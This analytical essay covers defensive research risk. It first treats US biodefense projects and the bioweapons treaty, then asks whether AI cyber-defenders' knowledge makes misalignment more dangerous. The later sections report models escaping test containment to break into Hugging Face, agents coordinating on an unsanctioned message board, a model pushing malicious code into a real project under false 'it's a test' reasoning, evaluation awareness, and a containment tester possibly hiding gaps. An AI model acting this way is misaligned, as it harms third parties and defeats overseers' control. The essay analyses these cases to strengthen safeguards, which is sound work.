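### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In the late 1990s US agencies began going further. Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed three secret projects in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*. The last column of the table gives Enemark's legal judgement of each project against the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, from *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

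| Project | What the agency did | What it wanted to know | Enemark's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (CIA) | Built and tested a partial copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, using harmless substitutes for germs | How well the bomb would spread its contents | The most likely of the three to have broken the treaty |
| Bacchus (Pentagon) | Built a small germ factory from parts on open sale, and made harmless substitutes in it | Whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed | Questionable at best |
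| Jefferson (Pentagon) | Planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described | Whether the US vaccine worked against it | Closer to permissible |

In two cases the agencies had first tried to avoid making anything. The CIA had looked for a Soviet bomb to buy, and American officials had asked Russia for a sample of the anthrax strain. Russia promised a sample but never sent it.

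The first part of the treaty's Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a government's purpose matters. The second part bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and makes no exception for defence. Enemark points out that a rifle used to stir paint was still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, a copy of a germ bomb is illegal even if its builders only want to measure what it does.

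Government lawyers concluded that Clear Vision was defensive and therefore allowed, though a State Department official argued that the ban covered even a partial model. In *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, Brugger reports that a former general counsel of the US arms control agency called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, told Miller and colleagues that the research was "foolish, but not illegal". But Enemark cites Leonard as saying that the treaty was never meant to legitimise delivery devices for defensive purposes.

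Enemark's reading fits the treaty's wording better than the government's. The CIA's model had no fuse, however, so one could argue that it was not a weapon. The case for Jefferson is much stronger, because small quantities of a germ can have a protective purpose.

### Whether the research improves countermeasures

In *Biological threat characterization research*, Petro and Carus (2005) argue for this work mainly as a way to set priorities. Intelligence about weapons programmes is often late or unclear, and advances in biology keep adding to the list of possible threats. A government cannot develop countermeasures to them all, so it needs to check which dangers are real, ideally by experiment.

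The Department of Homeland Security tried something like this when it ranked 28 germs in a risk assessment completed in January 2006. Okutani reports that the work exposed gaps in knowledge, including accepted beliefs that had no published scientific basis. The department then commissioned research to fill such gaps, according to Okutani. Its analysts ran the model twice, once with intelligence about terrorists and once assuming that terrorists could obtain every germ on the list, so that doubtful intelligence would not distort the ranking too much.

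Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, had made the opposing case in 2004 in *Biological Threat Assessment*. He objected most strongly to creating hypothetical germs to see what an enemy might do. Researchers who try this tend to assume that the enemy would approach the problem as they would, which he called "mirror-imaging". He also thought terrorists were far from being able to engineer germs at the time.

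Threat characterisation is much more useful when it starts from good knowledge of adversaries. Suppose an enemy could modify germs in 200 ways and defenders have time to study ten. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of studying the one the enemy uses, but they produce ten sets of dangerous results either way. A reliable report that narrows the enemy's options to 20 would raise the chance to 50%.

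Jefferson concerned a strain that already existed, rather than a guess of this kind. The US was giving its vaccine to millions of soldiers, and a test could show whether it protected them. Tucker accepts that such tests may occasionally be necessary, with special authorisation from the president. Gerald Parker, who ran the department's threat analysis, likewise said that its new research centre would not enhance germs for "what-if" studies, but might have to respond to validated information that somebody else had done so. The two men were closer on this than their general positions suggest, and disagreed more about secrecy and who should give permission.

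Watson, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government*, asked US experts in biosecurity and biodefence about the work and found broad support for continuing it under review. They also found a need for further discussion of "red lines" that researchers should not cross, and of when a topic has had enough research. These are the opinions of people in the field, and they don't measure whether the research has led to better vaccines.

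### Leaks and suspicion

Tucker thinks the gravest risk is that new germs or the knowledge of how to make them will leak, probably through a trusted insider. By June 2004 more than 11,000 people had permission to work with dangerous germs and toxins in the US, and background checks cannot catch everyone. The anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 support his concern about insiders, because the anthrax appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They are weaker evidence for the danger of new knowledge from threat characterisation, since anthrax had long been known.

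Secrecy can reduce leaks while still letting defenders use what they learn. Okutani describes a case in which researchers found a threat to the US water supply that changing a standard could remove. They told the Department of Agriculture, which could issue the revised standard without explaining why.

But other countries may suspect that secret research is a weapons programme. Tucker describes a *security dilemma*, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Governments cannot reliably observe one another's intentions, so they judge one another by their capabilities. Enemark notes, for example, that in 2005 the US State Department cited published Chinese research as grounds for suspicion, although the Department of Homeland Security's new research centre planned to study similar subjects.

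The reaction to the 2001 revelations was milder than Tucker's argument might suggest. Brugger found that European governments said nothing in public, though one European official complained that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was defensive. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the news, so the silence does not show that foreign governments were unconcerned. There is little public evidence that any country started a weapons programme because of the three projects.

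Openness does not guarantee trust either. Enemark quotes a Soviet defector who said officials in Moscow did not believe Nixon's announcement that the US was giving up its biological weapons. Even so, *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* recommends more transparency to avoid misunderstandings that could start an arms race. Tucker suggests a compromise in which the US would declare every biodefence project, including secret ones, but leave out technical details that could help an attacker. The US had not mentioned Clear Vision, Bacchus or Jefferson in its annual declarations under the treaty.

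### Protection from germs nobody has identified

Some biological defences work whatever the germ is, much as the placeholder works whatever someone types into the search box. Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air, and respirators keep them out of people's lungs. Far-ultraviolet light damages germs but barely penetrates human skin. The people who install these defences need to know that some diseases spread through the air. They also need to know how air moves through a building, which is system knowledge.

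Suppose ventilation replaces the air in the clinic's waiting room twice an hour, and a filter cleans another four roomfuls an hour. The removal rate rises from 2 to 6, so the level of germs from an infected patient settles at about a third of what it would have been. The effect on other patients depends on how much they were inhaling. In a standard model of airborne infection, someone who receives a dose d has a probability of infection of

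1 − e⁻ᵈ

Cutting a dose to a third lowers the risk from 9.5% to 3.3% if the dose was 0.1, but only from 95% to 63% if it was 3. Clean air therefore reduces risk by the smallest proportion for someone who sits beside a very infectious patient for hours.

Far-ultraviolet light has performed well in the laboratory. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022), lamps reduced the amount of bacteria in the air by about 98%, even though bacteria were released continuously. Evidence from occupied buildings is less clear. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge and colleagues, 2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes. The rate of respiratory infections was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the 95% confidence interval ran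 from 23% lower to 9% higher. Lamps in shared spaces cannot prevent infections that residents catch elsewhere, so cleaner air in one room may not greatly reduce infections overall.

Respirators have a similar gap between the laboratory and ordinary use. The filter in an American N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of test particles. But if a tenth of the air leaks in around the edges, the wearer may inhale about 14.5% of the particles instead of 5%, so fit matters more than a slightly better filter.

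Defenders can also detect a germ without knowing about it in advance. An ordinary test looks for a germ that somebody has already identified, while *metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage. A computer can then look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common, such as one that appears ten times in the first week and doubles every week. This method has the same weakness as the hospital's anomaly detector, because many harmless microbes also become more common from time to time, and somebody has to investigate them.

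Researchers in China used this kind of sequencing to identify the virus that causes COVID-19, so it can find an unknown germ. But they were examining patients who were already ill, and finding a new virus in sewage before doctors notice an outbreak is much harder. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems and examine how they failed.

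None of these measures cures anyone, and clean air does little against germs that spread through food or insect bites. Vaccines and most specific treatments need somebody to identify the germ first. Tucker therefore recommends drugs that work against many germs, and laboratories and factories that can respond within weeks or months of a new germ's discovery. Defenders would still need to understand the particular germ, but only after it appeared, and they would not have to create the germ themselves. His example is the 2003 outbreak of SARS, for which scientists quickly developed a diagnostic test and a candidate vaccine. Enemark is more cautious, because nobody had designed SARS to escape detection or released it in many places at once.

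### Why biological knowledge stays dangerous for longer

COVID-19 also shows how slow a biological patch can be. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and mass vaccination began in Britain and the US that December. This was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, and it relied on years of earlier research into related viruses. By contrast, the clinic's technician could rewrite the search box in an afternoon, and a large software company can send a repair to millions of machines within days.

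The delay gives secrets more time to leak. Suppose knowledge of a weakness has a 2% chance of leaking each year. If defenders can remove the weakness in two weeks, the chance of a leak before then is less than one in a thousand. If they need ten years, the chance is about 18%.

Human bodies are also much more alike than computer networks are. Knowledge of a flaw in the clinic's website is mostly useful against that clinic, but knowledge of a germ that defeats a widely used vaccine could threaten people in every country that uses it. Defenders cannot make that knowledge harmless by keeping an attacker out of one building.

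The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Defenders could remedy the threat to the water supply quickly because they didn't have to change people's bodies. Some computer flaws last for years on machines that nobody updates, and the list of a nuclear reactor's vital equipment stays dangerous for as long as the reactor runs. The important factor is how quickly defenders can remove a weakness everywhere it occurs, and removing bodily weaknesses usually takes a long time.

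### New rules for research and AI

US policy has recently moved towards Tucker's position. In 2025, following an executive order, the National Institutes of Health began to stop or suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes germs more harmful, for example by helping them spread. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* went further and banned federal funding for such work. The policy's premise is that some research carries risks greater than its possible benefits and should not take place anywhere.

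According to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the definition covers seven outcomes, including undermining vaccines or immunity. That sounds much like Jefferson's anthrax strain. But CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical countermeasures, so testing an existing vaccine might still be allowed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter rules find the wording vague.

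The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and better training instead. Safer facilities would reduce accidents but would do less to stop an insider from leaking what they learned from the research.

The government treats computer-based research differently. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor work combining biology with AI, and that the policy does not prohibit funding it. The distinction has some basis, since a computer model cannot itself infect anyone. But if an AI model learned how to make a germ more dangerous, that knowledge could remain useful to an attacker for years.

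Filtering an AI model's training data might work better in biology than it does for software attacks. A model can work out SQL injection from a programming manual and the code in front of it, but it is less likely to deduce the result of a biological experiment by reasoning alone. A developer could therefore leave out the most dangerous experimental results and still build an AI system that designs ventilation or looks for genetic sequences that are becoming more common in sewage. A system that tests vaccines against modified germs would be much harder to build that way, because it would need some of those results.

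## Whether a defender's knowledge makes misalignment more dangerous

An AI system that tested vaccines against modified germs would have to know some dangerous biology, and one that tests a hospital's network has to know how to attack it. For work like this, premise 1 of the opening argument is true. The conclusion follows only if the AI system must hold the knowledge itself (premise 2), the knowledge substantially increases the harm the system could do if misaligned (premise 3), and safeguards don't cancel that increase (premise 4).

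Nobody seems to have published a standard version of this argument or a standard reply to it. AI companies have come closest. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the models' growing skill at cyberattack as a reason for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. But that reason applies to any sufficiently skilled model, whatever its job. The four-premise argument includes the further claim that a defensive job adds to the danger.

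### Whether one system has to know everything

Organisations often limit the dangerous knowledge or access that any single employee has. An accounts department may stop the person who adds a supplier from approving payments to it, and US nuclear plants show their lists of vital equipment only to people who need them for their work. The clinic could divide the work among its AI defenders in the same way. One system would review the booking program's code without having access to the server. Another would watch the logs without seeing the code, and a third would install patches without seeing the list of flaws that don't yet have a patch.

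This has a drawback, because a serious attack may combine several minor flaws. Suppose a hospital divides its minor flaws at random among four AI systems, and an attacker could take control by combining three particular flaws. All three would go to the same system only one time in 16. About 94% of the time, then, no system would see the whole combination, which would hinder a misaligned system but also keep a well-behaved one from warning the hospital that the three flaws were urgent. A person could read all four lists, which is realistic for fifty flaws but not for ten thousand.

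It is easier to have one system find flaws and another fix them. The repairing system then learns about one flaw at a time, usually shortly before fixing it. The finding system still knows about every flaw it has found, so this separation reduces the number of systems that know the full backlog, but not to zero.

The organisation could also erase what the finding system has learned, which is easier with AI than with people. A language model's general knowledge is stored in numbers that its developer set during training. What it learns about the clinic on the job is stored in the text it is working on and any notes it has saved. If the clinic deletes both, and nobody trains the model on them, the model starts its next job with no memory of the last.

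Forgetting makes the work slower. If mapping a network takes six hours and each job then takes two, ten jobs take 26 hours with saved notes and 80 without. Forgetting also protects less than it seems to, because the clinic needs a written list of unfixed flaws and the AI system must read at least part of it to continue the work. The system can also find the same flaws again if it can still read the code. Wiping its memory is most useful for facts it came across once and could not easily rediscover, such as a password in an old email.

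A capable model can often work out what its owner has withheld. From the booking program's code, it could infer which database the clinic uses and roughly how the server is arranged, but not which days the technician is away or whether anybody reads the alarms. It is therefore very hard to keep general techniques from a strong model, but fairly easy to withhold some local knowledge.

Division also fails if the AI systems can pool what they know. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe about 1,200 agents that collaborated on a message board although OpenAI was testing them in separate closed environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the board "unsanctioned". An organisation that relies on separation therefore has to tell the systems not to communicate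 and also check that they can't.

So premise 2 is false as a general claim, because organisations can divide the knowledge. But a small organisation may have little reason to pay for this. The clinic would probably buy one AI product to review its code, install its patches and monitor its logs, and that product would hold all the local knowledge.

### What the job adds to a capable model

Premise 3 compares an AI system that has a defender's knowledge with the same system without it. The comparison is easy to get wrong because a strong model has general attack skill whatever job it is given. In July 2026, some models did a lot with little beyond that general skill.

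OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their tendency to refuse and given them no direct internet connection. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The models had no role in defending Hugging Face and no access to its source code. Hugging Face's security team, which had its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion.

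The models broke into a company they had never worked for, so such models can be dangerous without a defensive job. A defensive job can add to the danger, mainly by giving them local knowledge and access. However, we can't infer from one successful intrusion how often such attempts would fail, and the models used a substantial amount of computing just to get online.

How much local knowledge adds depends on how good the model already is. Suppose again that an attack has 20 steps that must all go right, but a system that has been defending the network can skip ten of them because it already knows where everything is.

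| Chance of success at each step | Outsider, 20 steps | Former defender, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 11% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% |

The weakest model improves ninefold but still usually fails. The middle one gains the most in absolute terms, 24 percentage points, and the strongest gains only about nine. If this is roughly right, local knowledge will matter less as models improve, because they will succeed without it. But the table doesn't cover detection. A defender that maintains the alarms knows which ones don't work, which could help even a model that never makes a mistake.

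An AI system's access can matter more than its knowledge of weak points. A system with full control of the clinic's server can delete the database without exploiting a vulnerability, so knowing about the flaw in the search box adds almost nothing to the harm it could do there. Such knowledge adds more when the system lacks that access, for example because it only reviews code, or when the same flaw exists on other people's machines.

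### How many open flaws a defender knows about

An AI system that searches for flaws in widely used software may learn about a great many before anyone fixes them. If the rates are steady, the number of known open flaws is

stock = rate of finding × time to fix

If a system finds 50 flaws a week and each takes 12 weeks to fix, there will be 600 known, unfixed flaws at any time. If each takes two weeks, there will be 100.

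By the same formula, a misaligned system with the same skill but no list would need 12 weeks to find 600 flaws for itself, so the list gives a 12-week head start. In this simple model, the head start equals the time to fix a flaw, so cutting that time to two weeks also cuts the head start to two weeks. Doubling the rate of finding flaws doubles the number on the list but leaves the head start unchanged, because a system that finds flaws twice as fast would also rebuild the list twice as fast.

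An attacker may need only one good flaw, though, so even 100 open flaws may be enough. Suppose one flaw in 100 would let a misaligned system achieve its goal. With 600 open flaws, it would have about six that worked, and about a 0.2% chance of having none. With 100, it would have one on average, and a 37% chance of having none. Fixing flaws faster therefore helps considerably but leaves a real danger.

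Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found with Mythos Preview did not yet have a patch. Any new search produces a figure like that at first, because fixes take time to arrive. In the example, all the flaws are open during the first 12 weeks. After a year the system has found 2,600, of which 600, or 23%, are open. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic had found flaws much faster than others had so far fixed them, but it is little help in estimating how long each fix would take.

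The formula holds only if the people making repairs can keep up. If they can fix only 40 flaws a week while the AI system finds 50, the backlog grows by 520 a year and the delay keeps lengthening. Such an organisation may improve its security more by paying for repairs than for more searching.

The danger also depends on which systems can read the list. A copy of Mythos Preview that works for a hospital has no access to what another copy found in a web browser the week before, unless someone gives it the records. The list is therefore dangerous mainly when it is available to the system doing the search, or to any system that can read the database where the reports are stored.

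### Weaknesses in cryptography and in the models' own containment

Some flaws take much longer than 12 weeks to remove. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. The weaknesses are mathematical, so better programming can't remove them. Users have to move to new standards that are meant to resist quantum computers and don't share these weaknesses. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They originally planned to take several years to move their own systems, but now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems sooner.

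Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. This keeps the details from people and models that couldn't have found the weaknesses themselves. It protects less against the models that did find them, which can probably find them again. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

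The day before the statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published a defence of such research, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which the companies cite. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but many cryptographers have long held that a cipher earns trust by surviving attempts to break it.

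Goldwasser's argument limits how much danger premise 3 can add. If others will soon find the same weakness, an AI system's early knowledge matters only until they do, though that may still be long enough to do harm. She is concerned with human adversaries, and an early warning helps defenders prepare for them. But a misaligned system that found the weakness itself could exploit it in the months before defenders responded.

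OpenAI has given its models more sensitive defensive work. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, in October 2026 the company had its strongest models attack the barriers that keep models in training away from the internet and from one another. The attacking models found ways through both. OpenAI's strongest models now test the containment continually, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

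This case supports premise 3 especially clearly, because the local knowledge concerns the barriers meant to limit a misaligned model. Instead of exploiting a gap immediately, such a model could leave it out of its report and let a later model use it. Repeating the test with a second copy of the same model would be a weak check, since the copy might leave out the same gap for the same reason. It would be better to use a different model or a human team.

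OpenAI is probably still right to run the tests. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped containment though nobody had asked them to look for weaknesses in it. Without deliberate tests, the company might learn about the next gap from another escape.

### Knowledge and disposition

A model that could do great harm may never try to. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 helps distinguish a model's abilities from its *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do with them. AISI had given several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test (AISI,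 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and in ten runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), leaving one case in the other models' 79 runs (about 1%). Those models had the same task, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

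Mythos 5 also seems to have known enough to realize it should stop. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the scenario in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

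In other cases, a false belief caused more of the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Local knowledge might have helped here, because a model that knows which machines belong to the hospital it defends is less likely to attack someone else's by accident.

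Newer models seem to behave better even though they are more skilled. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to leave its test environment. In tests in a deliberately weakened environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

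Some of this improvement may be due to the tests themselves, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only while it suspects this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 35% of Mythos 5.1's. Anthropic published little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in AISI's scenario because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

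Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved well in 43% of the scenarios only because it suspected a test, and would otherwise have gone out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 did. Its true rate of going out of bounds would then be about 20% instead of 3.1%, still half the older model's rate. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so this rough calculation only illustrates the size of the uncertainty.

If misaligned behaviour is what does the harm, one might conclude that a defender's knowledge hardly matters. But knowledge and disposition multiply each other:

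expected harm = chance of trying × chance of success × damage

In the earlier table, local knowledge raised the middle model's chance of success from 36% to 60%. To keep the expected harm the same, its chance of trying would have to fall by 40%, for example from ten in a million to six. That is a small reduction compared with the roughly twelvefold fall between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, if that fall is genuine. Access can make the required reduction much larger because it can also increase the damage. If taking the job let a system reach a thousand clinics' records instead of one clinic's, the system might need to be a thousand times less likely to try.

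Premise 3 is therefore true for some jobs, but the amount varies so widely that "materially" can't have one answer for all defensive work.

### Patching, limited access and human approval

Fast patching stops anyone from exploiting a known flaw, including the AI system that found it. It works best when one supplier can repair every copy of a program. It does much less for organisations that are slow to install patches. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other services. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes the letter as describing a "limited window" for strengthening defences. Patching also doesn't make knowledge of a particular system out of date, because a hospital's most important server is still its most important after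 the update.

AI companies limit which customers can use a model's strongest abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to restrict those abilities in its Astra model to trusted testers at first, after finding that the model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. According to their *System Card* (2026), every user can search source code for vulnerabilities, but only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. These limits mostly address misuse by people, and they would not stop a misaligned model working for a trusted customer.

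Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argues that the unequal availability of models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. Hugging Face had to use openly available models to investigate an attack by some of the world's strongest models. It succeeded, but an organization with less technical expertise, such as a clinic, might not.

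The second kind of limit applies to the AI system itself and bears on premise 4. The clinic can let a code reviewer work on a copy of the program, with no patient data and no connection to anything else. The reviewer would do its job just as well, and a misaligned one could damage very little, although it could still put a new flaw into the code it returned. A system that responds to break-ins can't work this way. The water utility in CISA's exercise isolated its first compromised computer within two minutes, which required the power to disconnect real machines.

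Such limits also have to work. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company described as highly isolated. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but somebody must first notice a problem. Jackson and Ford write that one of the company's teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the intrusion.

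Human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one. Suppose the hospital's AI defender proposes 200 actions a day and one employee has 400 minutes to review them. That leaves two minutes per action, which is too little to understand a firewall change. If the employee reviews only the ten actions that could do lasting damage, such as copying records elsewhere or giving an account new permissions, each gets 40 minutes. But someone has to identify those ten correctly, which takes knowledge of the system and some knowledge of attack techniques.

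The reviewer should also not rely on the AI system's account of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like Mythos 5's could make monitoring harder. A reviewer who reads that a machine is only a test copy should check this against the hospital's records.

Combining safeguards helps, but less than simple arithmetic suggests. If three safeguards each failed 10% of the time, independently, all three would fail together once in a thousand times. But an AI defender that maintains the alarms, handles the patches and prepares the reports for approval may know the weaknesses of all three. The safeguards would then protect less against the defender itself, because their failures would no longer be independent. The hospital can reduce this problem by having another supplier, or its own staff, maintain the safeguards on the defender.

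### Which defensive work the argument reaches

The argument is strong for some defensive jobs and weak for others. The table assumes a capable model that already has general attack skill.

| Defensive work | What the job adds | What safeguards can do | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language | Some of that program's weak points | Remove most of the addition, if the system works on a copy and the new version soon replaces the old | Weak |
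| Making backups | Access to all the data, and system knowledge | Keep one copy out of the system's reach | Weak, though the access itself is dangerous |
| Choosing which patches to install first | A list of unpatched machines | Keep the system offline, and shorten the list by patching | Moderate |
| Writing detection rules | Knowledge of what the alarms miss | Let another system or person test and install the rules | Moderate |
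| Finding flaws in widely used software | A stock of open flaws that affect many organisations | Shrink the stock by fixing flaws quickly, where anyone can | Strong while the flaws remain open |
| Watching and repairing a live network | Nearly all the local knowledge, and powerful access | Require approval for lasting changes, at some cost in speed | Strong |
| Testing an AI company's containment | Gaps in the barriers around the models themselves | Repair gaps quickly, and use a different model as a check | Very strong |

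The danger from a system's access is separate from any danger from its knowledge. A misaligned backup system could publish every patient's record, so a clinic has good reason to care about its alignment. But the system could do this using only its access to the records, so it would be just as dangerous without any knowledge of attacks such as SQL injection.

The argument's conclusion also compares defenders with AI systems that openly attack. A defensive system with full control of a real hospital's network needs stronger alignment than an attacking system confined to a closed copy of a network with invented patient records. The defender could interrupt treatment on its first day, while the attacker may be unable to harm anyone. But the attacker needs the stronger alignment if it tests the networks of working hospitals and the defender rewrites old code on an isolated machine.
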